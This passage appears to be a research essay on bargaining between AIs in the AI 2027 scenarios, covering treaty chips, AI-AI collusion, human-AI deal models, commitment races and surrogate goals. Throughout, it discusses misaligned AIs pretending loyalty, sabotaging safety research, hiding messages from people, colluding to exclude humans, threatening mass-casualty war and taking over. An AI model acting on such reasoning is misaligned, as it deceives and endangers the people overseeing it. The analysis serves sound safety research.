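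The main proposal for treaty chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts an AI chip and a second processor inside a sealed enclosure that protects both from tampering. The second processor monitors the AI chip and can enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on how much computation goes into training a model. Anyone could inspect the designs, so China wouldn't have to rely on America's account of how they worked. *AI 2027* mentions flexHEGs as the sort of mechanism its AIs have in mind.

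*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists the enclosure, the second processor and the automatic checking of rules as future projects. A way to record a chip's computations accurately also remains to be developed. Without it, the second processor can't distinguish training a new model from answering customers' questions.

In 2024, supporters of flexHEG hoped to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. They made a promising start in November 2024, with about $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype. *Can hardware save us from software* reports that progress then appears to have stalled, with no active flexHEG projects and nothing ready to deploy. Secure hardware is expensive to develop and doesn't necessarily bring in much revenue. A few startups, such as Tamper Sec, are working on physical protection for powerful computers. In *Faster AI Diffusion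 Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for governments to back an open research programme, perhaps like those of DARPA, the American military's research agency.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats existing chips as one of the main difficulties, which even a perfect new chip would not solve. Countries could attach separate monitoring devices to the chips they already have and rely partly on whistleblowers. Several independent methods would help because a cheat would have to get past all of them, but engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices.

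The slow progress matters less for a treaty between superintelligences than for one between people. The AIs in *AI 2027* can design better chips themselves, and they are confident that a scheme like this would work if each side helped to design the devices, supervised their installation and allowed regular inspections. But they still have to manufacture the chips and manage without them for months. Veld notes in the AI Futures Project's scenario that the temporary measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand. Given the slow progress so far, that investment is one of the more optimistic assumptions in the story.

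### Which ending has the more believable deal?

The deal in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is easier to believe than the one in the race ending, mainly because the two AIs are much closer in ability. In February 2028, the American AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 200 and the Chinese AI by a factor of 150. America's lead grows after that, but China's DeepCent-2 should still have a reasonable chance of understanding what Safer-4 puts into Consensus-1. In the race ending, Agent-5 is far ahead of DeepCent-2.

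A large gap in ability does little harm to the gradual replacement of chips. Suppose America has twice as many chips as China and Agent-5 gets ten times as much out of each one as DeepCent-2 does. America is then 20 times as strong as China, but the threshold is only 47.5% of American chips, because Consensus-1 would be using much of America's strength against Agent-5. However strong America is, it never has to replace more than half of its chips. This holds only if Consensus-1 uses them as well as Agent-5 does and is impartial, and DeepCent-2 has no good way to find out whether it is impartial.

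Consensus-1 also has a simpler job under the slowdown deal. It has to enforce a treaty and a division of space, and DeepCent-2 can at least read the terms and compare them with the design. Under the race deal, it has to hold the values of two very different AIs, in the right proportions, forever. Agent-5 could easily leave out DeepCent-2's values, or give them so little weight that they never affected anything. Consensus-1 would still cure diseases, build robots and kill everyone in 2030, and DeepCent-2 could do nothing because it would already have given up its chips.

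## Why would the AIs deal with each other and not with humans?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing. It could warn the Chinese government and ask for a reward. Instead it allies with Agent-5, a much stronger AI that might later cheat it, and the story doesn't explain this choice.

The question came up in July 2025 in replies to Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes along with the story until the AIs kill everyone, but thinks people could defend themselves much better than the story suggests. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo reposted the essay with comments. He expected nearly all the advanced technology of 2028 and 2029 to come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, so if those two made a deal, they could shut out everyone else.

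The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that having many different AIs wouldn't protect anyone if they were all misaligned, because they might overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson, another researcher, asked why the AIs would conspire with each other and not with some group of humans.

### Would one of the AIs talk?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Davidson argues that a conspiracy among AIs is fragile because a single misaligned AI that sides with humans can expose all the others. Humans can also make their offers openly, while the AIs have to sound each other out in secret.

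In *AI 2027*, though, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 each know that the other is only pretending to be loyal, so if one informed on the other, it would probably be accused in return. Officials who heard both accusations might switch off both AIs, which would be good for humanity but bad for the informer. An offer to an informer would therefore have to include protection as well as payment.

Finnveden favoured offering deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Once AIs were far more capable than people, people probably couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth. Davidson asked about debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Finnveden expected it to fail, mainly because an AI may know things the judge can't check, but also because it can make an argument too tangled for anyone to find the flaw.

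Davidson replied that some evidence is simple, such as an AI's attempt to copy its weights to an outside computer, or experiments showing that it knew an answer and withheld it. Plotters could stick to schemes too complicated for an informer to explain, but they would then have fewer to choose from. Finnveden's last reply doesn't dispute this. But simple evidence doesn't always persuade people. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 despite the signs of sabotage.

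### Whose promises are more believable?

Davidson tentatively thought that humans were better able than AIs to make believable promises, because humans have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding. AIs that plan to seize power have to lie and break the law, which gives their fellow plotters little reason to trust them. Revolutionaries often turn on each other in a similar way. Davidson allowed that a superintelligence might have ways of binding itself to a promise that people wouldn't know about or would refuse to use.

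Finnveden doubted that the AIs would rely on promises at all, and expected them to try to arrange things so that each still had some bargaining power after the takeover. Consensus-1, once it exists, is such an arrangement. Davidson answered that humans could make similar arrangements and would have the courts as well. Finnveden's last reply on this point was that this would be hard unless a government was involved, because a few individuals can't easily give an AI legal rights that other people are unlikely to reverse, or weapons that would let it punish a broken promise.

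Finnveden and Davidson also discussed how much humans would have to offer. Finnveden put the chance that humanity would offer AIs a large part of all future resources below 50%, even if the offer would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that an AI might settle for a tiny part of the universe if each extra galaxy mattered less to it than the one before, in which case a few people could provide it without asking everyone else. Finnveden agreed that an AI like this might be happy with a large bitcoin wallet, but had been thinking of AIs that always want more.

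DeepCent-2, with its plans for the stars, seems to be one of those, so a bitcoin wallet wouldn't get it very far.

Finnveden also considered whether AIs might bungle their deals as badly as humans do. His first thought was that companies would keep making AIs smarter until they stopped bungling. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals, and that humans might not be. Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario in which humans win by making deals, as he had asked Buterin to do for defensive technology. Davidson didn't post one in the thread. A scenario would have helped, because the remaining disagreement was about whether particular people would make a good offer in time.

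### A deal that only one side can break

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, GideonF, suggested a deal in which one of three misaligned AIs uses humanity's resources to defeat the other two and gets 80% of the reachable universe in return. An equal split among the three AIs would give it only a third.

Thane Ruthenis objected that humans couldn't check or enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Asking the AI for tools to check its good faith wouldn't help, because it would rig them. Even if it offered a mathematical proof, it might exploit a bug in the software that checked the proof, or a mistake in how people understood what the proof showed.

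Ruthenis's objection gives humans a strong reason to refuse the deal, but it doesn't give the AI a reason not to propose it. An AI that can safely break its promise can expect 100% of the universe instead of 80%, so it would prefer a partner that is easy to cheat to a rival superintelligence that might catch it cheating. The objection therefore suggests that each misaligned AI would look for human allies and betray them later, rather than deal only with other AIs. This is roughly how Agent-5 treats the American government.

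Both kinds of deal can happen at the same time. Agent-5 uses America's trust to get robots and factories, and its alliance with DeepCent-2 stops the only observer that could detect its deception from interfering. Humans are useful to Agent-5 as long as they believe it, but DeepCent-2 never believed Agent-5, so Agent-5 has to offer DeepCent-2 something.

### The common-sense case

A more familiar argument for an alliance of AIs compares them to two industrial nations, old enemies, that both want the land of a tribe with no modern technology. A leader of the tribe tries to play them off against each other, but they end up dividing the land between them. The two nations meet far more often than either meets the leader, and they can settle in a minute what the leader needs a day to explain. They also have other business, such as a trade treaty, so each can give way on the tribe's land in return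 for something it wants more.

Rival AIs wouldn't have to like or trust each other to make deals that exclude humans. They would only have to negotiate with each other faster and more often than with humans, since every meeting is a chance to improve the terms at humans' expense. They could also hide messages in ordinary text or computer code, where people wouldn't notice them, and they might reason so similarly that each could predict what the other would agree to. Letting humans into the negotiations would mean sharing the gains with one more party.

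Colonial powers often fought each other, and local peoples took sides. Some of these peoples fared better than others, partly because of the allies they chose, but few gained overall. Colonial history is therefore much stronger evidence that the weaker party usually loses than that the stronger parties cooperate.

People might also be able to keep the AIs from negotiating by making them handle one request at a time and then forget it, as software services often do. An AI that briefly works on a hospital patient's treatment and then starts afresh on the design of a building has little opportunity to plot. But neither Agent-5 nor DeepCent-2 works under such limits. Their governments have given them long projects, access to each other's public output and eventually weapons.

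A more basic objection is that the AIs may not all be equally misaligned. Those that care somewhat about humans share at least that goal, so they could form a natural coalition with people. The others may have nothing in common except their indifference to humans, and might form a weaker coalition with each other out of necessity. The democracies that fought together in the Second World War disagreed about many things, but they had more in common with each other than with Germany or Japan.

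Veld's scenario follows this pattern, with Elara-3 on the human side, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 still end up with three-quarters of space. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, no strong AI is even partly on the human side, so the coalition can't form. That may be bad luck or typical. Kokotajlo expects a company that took the time to align its AI properly would fall more than three months behind. The commenter abramdemski added that hundreds of competing companies might not help either, because they would all use similar training methods and data.

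People have also disagreed about which partner an ordinary AI would choose. In an online discussion, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, one participant expected most AIs to end up working with some group of humans, probably the group that made them or worked with them most closely. Dai suggested that AIs that improve themselves would probably end up with explicit goals, which would be harder to manipulate and easier to combine in a joint successor. On that view, an AI might side with its makers at first and become a better partner for other AIs as it improved.

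### Why humans and AIs might find it hard to make peace

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to humans and AIs. He considers AIs that are about as powerful as humans, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to fight even if both were rational.

One reason is that humans and AIs would struggle to agree on who would win a war between them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Some people might refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent. They would put their own chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to offer the AI anything.

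The balance of power would also keep changing as AIs improved, and the terms people most want would change it further. An off switch would weaken the AI, and permission to improve itself would strengthen it. An off switch is also hard to compromise on because it is hard to divide.

Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs couldn't agree on limits to a war once it started. Human armies sometimes spare civilians or avoid poison gas because each expects the other to do the same. An AI may have no civilians or cities to spare in return. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

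Two AIs would have some of these problems but not others. DeepCent-2 can see through Agent-5, so it can probably estimate Agent-5's chances better than any general could. Both AIs run on chips in data centres, so each has something the other can threaten or agree to spare. But a quickly improving AI is as hard for another AI to bargain with as it is for a human. So DeepCent-2 would find Agent-5 easier to understand than Beijing would, but not necessarily easier to trust.

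Goldstein suggests making AIs more like people, perhaps even giving them a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides have borders to respect. He also suggests building AIs in many different ways to make it harder for them to act together. If similarity helps two parties make peace, developers would want each AI to resemble humans and differ from other AIs, though current practice is probably closer to the opposite.

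### What humans can sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way out through trade. They treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another, and assume that the AIs are strong enough to do great harm but not strong enough to be sure of winning. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, with payoffs like these:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
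|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. A contract not to fight wouldn't solve this, because if the AIs broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps no humans left to bring a case.

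Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that they can trade in small amounts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each side has made more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which is more than either could get by attacking.

Repeated trade keeps the peace only if both sides are patient. If they trade once a week forever, a side that discounts the future by more than about 3% a year gains more from a successful attack than from trade. Even a patient side does best by attacking first if it expects to be attacked. But if peaceful trade is worth 10,000 in total to each side, each should keep the peace when it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the other will. In this example, trade greatly reduces how much trust they need,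 though they still need some.

Because the model has only one AI player, it can't show an AI choosing between a human partner and another AI. But the legal proposal does affect that choice. Courts could enforce honest trade agreements between two AIs as well as between an AI and a person, but they wouldn't enforce an agreement to overthrow the government. An AI with legal rights would therefore have more to lose by joining such a plot.

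*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) includes rival superintelligences in its model. Each cares nothing for humans and is too strong for them to punish, but controls only its own area. If it takes everything people produce, they move to a rival that takes less. Suppose it can take 10 units this year but only 2 a year afterwards because many people have left, or take 6 every year without driving people away. It does better by taking 6 if it values next year's income more than half as much as this year's.

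Competition helps people here even though none of the AIs is friendly. But the AIs could do better by agreeing not to accept each other's refugees, since people would then have nowhere to go. Thompson finds that even then, a patient AI would leave people enough to make them keep working, much as a sensible dictator would. Even an AI with only one chance to take anything might pay in advance if people refused to produce more than they needed until it paid.

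The agreement about refugees would be hard to keep. Any of the AIs could gain by secretly letting people in, just as a member of an oil cartel can gain by secretly selling more than its quota. The AIs would need something like Consensus-1 to stop this, so in Thompson's model they have a reason to want an alliance but no easy way to maintain it.

Thompson's model depends on people producing something the AI wants. He argues, for example, that a superintelligence might leave zinc production to humans because it has better things to do. But by 2030 in *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 wants the land people live on more than anything they could produce there.

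### When the AI no longer needs anyone

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much an AI would give humans in return for their help. The model divides a fixed stock of resources between humans and an AI, and the AI produces less if humans get too little to keep working. If the AI doesn't care about people, it gives them only what their help is worth to it.

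Suppose the AI can produce 80% as much without humans as with them. It would then give up to 20% of the resources to keep their help, because with that help it can produce as much from the remaining 80% as it could alone from all of them. Suppose also that AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only 10% to be as well off as before. Both sides could then accept a deal that gives people between 10% and 20%. But if the AI can produce 95% as much on its own, it will offer at most 5%, and people will be worse off than if it had never existed.

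These figures depend on whether the AI still needs humans. Making the AI more powerful doesn't change the figures by itself, since it multiplies what the AI produces both with and without humans. Humans can also gain leverage by threatening to do damage. If they could destroy a tenth of what the AI could produce, its limit in the second case would rise from 5% to 15%. But the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of the total as the AI's output grows.

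Rivalry among AIs can raise the human share only up to what human help is worth, so it doesn't help people whose help is worth nothing. Rivalry among humans lowers their share, because an AI that can get the same thing from several groups can play them off against each other until each accepts no more than it would get without a deal. America and China weaken their own bargaining positions in this way as each tries to outdo the other at giving its AIs factories and weapons.

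Mohseni applies the same reasoning to legal rights. He argues that the gains from trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on disappear once the AI can do without people, and that only an AI that cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, can then enforce the law. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, so the two papers describe different stages and disagree mostly about how long the earlier one will last.

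In the model, coalitions with partly aligned AIs also look unpromising for humans. If an AI's desire for resources grows without limit as it becomes more capable, it will leave people as well off as they were only if it cares about them almost completely. An AI that cared about them a little might join the human side and still leave them worse off.

Such coalitions may also be unstable. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors could prevent this by catching half of the misaligned AIs and taking 40% of their resources, an average penalty of 20%. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, they catch a smaller share as more AIs become misaligned. With these numbers, the misaligned AIs take over once they are more than half of the population. Davidson's informer is therefore most useful while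 most of the AIs are still loyal.

### Paying an AI that is too weak to win

This suggests that humans should make their offers early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which Davidson and Finnveden both commented on, is the most practical proposal for doing so. A schemer here is an AI that pretends to be loyal while working towards its own goals, and an early schemer is one with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

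In the opening story, an AI company automates its software engineering in March 2028 with a model that is secretly misaligned. The model can't take over, so it mostly does its job but quietly sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a stronger model, which is also misaligned and eventually leads to an AI takeover. The company might have prevented this by paying the first model to reveal what was wrong with it, stop the sabotage and point out security holes.

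The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees had a duty to further the AI's interests, within the law. Most of it would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. The AI would then have a stake in humans staying in control.

The early AI could instead help the later AI and hope for a reward. But the two may well have different goals, and the later AI can't promise anything because it doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research compares the early AI to someone who thinks of betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful, which has worked for some traitors and not for others.

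By a rough calculation, humans and the early AI could both gain from a wide range of deals. Suppose that without a deal, humans have a 50% chance of keeping control, the later AI has a 49% chance of taking it, and the early AI has a 1% chance. With a deal, the early AI gives up its own attempt to take control, and its help raises the human chance to 80%. If the early AI values the future in proportion to its share, it should accept anything above 1.25% of what humans end up controlling, and humans could offer anything below 37.5% and still gain. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that humans would keep their promise, it would want at least 12.5%, which is still well below the most that humans could offer.

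In this example, an AI with a 40% chance of winning on its own would want at least half, which is more than its help is worth to humans. So even a generous government may have little to offer an AI that is close to winning.

Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle to deals between humans and AIs. An AI that admits to being misaligned gives away its most valuable secret, and the company might use the information to retrain it. The AI may not even remember the conversation afterwards. Companies also routinely test AIs by telling them things that aren't true, so a real offer would look much like another test. Redwood suggests that companies reserve a special signal for statements that are never lies, and build up a record of paying promptly for small favours. Setting up the foundation before anyone needs it would also help.

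DeepCent-2 looks like a reasonable candidate in early 2028, since it is too far behind Agent-5 to expect to win alone. But its position differs slightly from the one Redwood describes, because the stronger AI already exists and can make its own offer.

Suppose Agent-5 offers DeepCent-2 a fifth of space, and DeepCent-2 thinks there is an even chance that Agent-5 is lying. If DeepCent-2 values space in proportion to its share, the offer is worth a tenth of space. If DeepCent-2 and China had a 20% chance of defeating Agent-5 by themselves, Beijing could match the offer only by promising DeepCent-2 half of space and being completely believed. If a warning from DeepCent-2 had a 60% chance of getting the American government to switch Agent-5 off, Beijing would need to promise only a sixth. Beijing's best chance of outbidding Agent-5 therefore depends on Washington believing a warning from a Chinese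 AI.

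## Could the bargaining go badly wrong?

The AIs in *AI 2027* and in Veld's 2026 scenario always settle. But two parties that both want a deal can still end up fighting if each has already bound itself not to back down. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger. In a commitment race, each party hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does.

### Two demands for 70%

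In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

Suppose A and B are equally strong AIs with 100 units to divide. Each can bind itself in advance to accept no less than 70, or it can wait. If only one binds itself, the other gives in. If both do, they fight, and each gets 10 on average.

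| | B waits | B binds itself to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50 each | A 30, B 70 |
| **A binds itself to 70** | A 70, B 30 | 10 each |

Each AI has to choose whether to bind itself or wait before it learns what the other has done. If A thinks B will bind itself with probability q, A expects 70 − 60q from binding itself and 50 − 20q from waiting. Binding is better whenever q is below 50%. So if each AI puts the chance at 30%, both correctly calculate that they should bind themselves, and both get 10 when they could have had 50 if both had waited.

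A more destructive war makes binding less tempting but doesn't remove the danger. If fighting were worth −50 to each side, A would still bind itself whenever it thought B was less than 20% likely to do the same.

Kokotajlo calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who will probably give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Which agent moved first depends on how much each had learned about the other's commitments when it made its own, not on which committed earlier in time.

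AIs can end up at war even if neither makes greedy demands. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each bind themselves to punish bullies, but one defines bullying as asking for more than Nash's bargaining solution allows, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war. In the earlier case where B could get at most 30% of the prize, the AIs would be fighting over about three percentage points, because those two rules gave A 70% and about 73%.

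### Why is there no commitment race in AI 2027?

Kokotajlo had written about commitment races before he co-wrote AI 2027, in which rival superintelligences settle their differences without a commitment race. Its footnote about a "game-theoretic calculation" assumes that the AIs already agree on how to calculate.

One possible explanation is that the AIs have no good way to bind themselves when they start to bargain. DeepCent-2 can't easily prove to Safer-4 that it will never accept less than a certain share. The chips for Consensus-1 would let the two AIs make firm commitments, but they come only after the deal, when the AIs are making those commitments together.

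This works less well for the race ending. Agent-4 can choose its successor's goals, so before it knew much about DeepCent-2 or what commitments DeepCent-2 might have made, it could have built Agent-5 never to accept less than 95% of space. Nothing in the story suggests that it did.

A war would also have been much harder to write, which influenced Veld's scenario and may have influenced *AI 2027*. The omission doesn't show that Kokotajlo had stopped worrying. The 2019 post presents its claims as weakly held, but in September 2020 Kokotajlo added a note calling its subject one of the most important things to think about.

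### Would a superintelligence see the trap coming?

An AI clever enough to outwit humanity can surely see that both sides do badly if each demands 70%. It might also find a better policy than always giving in or always fighting. In the game above, suppose A gives in to a demand for 70 slightly less than two-thirds of the time and fights otherwise. B then expects a little under 50 from demanding 70, so it does better by asking for half.

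But A's policy deters B only if B learns of it before binding itself to a demand. If B has already done so, believing A would give in, the two will fight about a third of the time. A's policy was sensible, and B's demand may have been too, given what B believed.

Kokotajlo gives a more general reason why intelligence might not be enough. An early commitment can influence everyone who learns of it later, so an AI has a reason to make one before it has thought the matter through. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Toddlers can't make themselves carry out such threats, but an AI may be brilliant in 2029 and still be stuck with a rule it adopted in 2027.

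People seldom get into fights of this kind, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons not to be reassured by that. A person can't decide on a whim to devote a lifetime to revenge, while an AI might only have to change some code. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and may not expect to meet many others who would exploit a reputation for weakness. People also do make brutal threats when no authority is strong enough to stop them.

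*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, made the most confident case that the bargaining need not go badly wrong. It argued that an AI could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The more modest idea that remained was to make commitments that limit the damage when two demands overlap slightly.

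A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* worked out an example in which two sides each demand 51% of the prize. Each side destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so only 6% is wasted.

The same rule destroys much more when the demands are larger. Two sides that each demand 60% end up with 20% each, and if both demand two-thirds or more, they destroy everything. So the rule would help AIs that almost agree, but not A and B.

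### Choosing a strategy before the talks

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, has tried to describe the problem more generally. In June 2026 DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, set out a model with two AIs, Alice and Bob, who want the same resource. It works like this:

1. Alice and Bob each decide what to bind themselves to, and when. A commitment can be partial. Alice might rule out any share below 50%, or leave the remaining decisions to a successor.
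2. They decide how much to find out about each other's commitments, for example through a server that both trust. Alice might refuse to look, to show Bob that he can't influence her by committing first.
3. They can use the remaining time to think, or to develop better ways of making commitments.
4. Each settles on a "program", a full set of instructions for the talks. It can respond to the other's program. Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.
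5. Once each knows the other's program, the talks begin. The programs state their demands and what they will do if there is no deal. If the demands fit together, Alice and Bob divide the resource. If Alice wants 50% and Bob wants 70%, each does what its program prescribes, which may mean war.

By the model's fifth step, the programs have largely determined the outcome. In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 seem to begin their talks in July 2028 with nothing decided, but under the model the dangerous choices would have come earlier, perhaps when somebody trained the AIs or when one AI designed the next. DiGiovanni imagines AIs bargaining over, among other things, the rules for a successor they train together, much like Consensus-1.

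The model also adds to Fearon's explanations for war. Alice and Bob have no private information about their strength, and each can make promises that the other will believe. They may still fight, because neither knows which strategy the other will choose. Believable promises solve Fearon's commitment problem, but they also make it possible for Alice and Bob to lock themselves into incompatible demands.

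DiGiovanni considers three ways out in a later essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*. The simplest is for Bob to look at Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can anticipate this and write a program that asks for more if Bob has looked. Using the payoffs from the earlier game, suppose she asks for 70 if he looks and probably for 50 if he doesn't. If Bob looks, he is sure to get 30. If he demands 50 without looking, he gets 50 unless Alice has asked for more, in which case they fight and he gets 10. He does better by not looking as long as he thinks the chance of a fight is below 50%.

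This depends on Alice finding out that Bob read her program. If he could read it without her noticing, he could safely adjust his demand. But if Alice expected him to do that, she would have a reason to demand 70 from the start.

Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever the two sides would otherwise clash. This has the same weakness, because Alice can demand more from any program that backs down.

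The third way out is for Alice and Bob to think alike. If each knew that the other would reason the same way, each could choose a fair demand and count on the other to do the same. DiGiovanni replies that two AIs could share a theory of how to make decisions and still see the situation differently or give the most weight to different evidence. In *AI 2027* the rivals might reason more alike than most, since DeepCent had a stolen copy of Agent-2 to learn from, but by 2028 both sides' AIs have changed a lot.

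Experience might not help much either. Alice could study Bob's past behavior, but no earlier negotiation would have had stakes like these. This argument seems right for a deal over the whole of space, which the two AIs expect to make only once.

DiGiovanni shows that these remedies can fail, which undermines the idea that two superintelligences are bound to agree, but doesn't conclude that conflict is inevitable, or even that risking it is rational. The argument also leaves open how often the remedies would fail. That depends on what the AIs believe about each other, and nobody has a good way to predict that.

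### A less destructive way to disagree

If two AIs can't be sure of reaching a deal, they might still agree to make a failure less harmful. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda of April 2026, two AIs negotiate over what values to give a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and if they can't agree, the second AI will set off a doomsday device. To avoid this, each adds a clause to its program under which, if the other has a similar clause and their demands clash, both will try to take over without doomsday devices. Their demands stay the same and they still fight, but the fight is less destructive for both.

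The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this approach is unusually robust because the AIs don't have to agree on what would be fair. In its examples, neither side has to lower its demands, so neither becomes easier to exploit, and neither raises them, so conflict doesn't become more likely.

Making a clash less harmful might lead the sides to demand more. Suppose A and B agree to replace war with a milder contest, so that a clash leaves each with 25 instead of 10. This can't hurt either of them if they behave as before. But A now does better by binding itself to a demand of 70 unless it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do the same.

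Suppose that each side binds itself just often enough to leave the other indifferent between binding itself and waiting:

| | War (10 each) | Milder contest (25 each) |
|---|---|---|
| How often each side binds itself | 50% | 80% |
| How often they clash | 25% | 64% |
| What each gets on average | 40 | 34 |

The change was supposed to help both sides but has made both worse off. Economists call this moral hazard. For example, a driver with generous insurance may take less care.

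The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises the problem and expects each party to join only if joining doesn't encourage the other to demand more. This could mean that a party's demands mustn't depend on whether the other joins, or that they mustn't depend on whether it expects the other to join. The second version may require more careful planning, and the Center hasn't settled whether it is necessary. An earlier result by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each side would choose to take part and neither would do worse than by giving in completely. In the 70% game, this would guarantee each side at least 30. But if a clash were worth 30 to each, binding would never be worse than waiting, so the condition about demands would matter even more.

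According to the agenda, advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but people or early AIs might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never get approval for a change that would make later threats less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for when the AI can't consult any humans. Developers would have to word it very carefully, because a misaligned AI might use it as an excuse to change its own values.

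### What would paying Agent-4 teach others?

The change of values in that example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal given to an AI so that threats target that goal instead of what the AI's principal cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

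Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to work. If Bob's AI refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

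In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 threaten a war that could kill a great many people, and Elara-3 lets them have three-quarters of space. Other AIs might learn from this that threats work. As Kokotajlo points out, even a selfish child won't hand over lunch money to a bully if it means losing more later. Suppose Elara-3 would lose 50 units in a war and 20 by conceding. It still loses less by conceding if that leads to one more demand of the same size, for a total of 40, but it loses more if that leads to two, for a total of 60.

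Elara-3 could reply that there won't be many later threats, because Consensus-1 will soon be in charge. But until the new chips are ready, another AI could acquire its own biological weapons, or Agent-4 could ask for more. The shutdown of most AI chips makes both less likely.

Elara-3's willingness to give in matters even more before the threat than after it. Agent-4 contacts Elara-3 because it thinks a deal is possible. If Agent-4 had known that Elara-3 would never give in, it might have had less reason to build such a frightening arsenal.

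Agent-4 and Deep-2 have little to lose, so they might attack even if nobody would make concessions to prevent it, and refusing to concede wouldn't necessarily protect anyone. Alice, by contrast, has no use for her advertisements except to put pressure on Bob.

The settlement seems to cover both kinds of danger. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 value space in proportion to how much they get, 10% of it would be worth as much to them as their 10% chance of winning a war, even if the war did them no harm. They get another 65 percentage points because Elara-3 and the people it represents have much more to lose. These extra points are the most likely to encourage other threats, because they reward the ability to hurt people more than the ability to win.

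A surrogate goal might have helped with some of this. If Elara-3 had learned to mind something harmless as much as mass death, Agent-4 could have threatened that instead. But this wouldn't have stopped Agent-4 from killing people whenever that helped it to win. The Center on Long-Term Risk also thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so it may be too late for Elara-3 to adopt one by the time it hears from Agent-4 in December.

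### Can a language model have a surrogate goal?

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

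A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it used to give in to the ordinary one. The researchers measured this by sampling each model's answer 20 times per scenario. They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
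- A three-step method first asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat. A fresh copy of the conversation, with no mention of surrogate goals, then answered the rewritten version.
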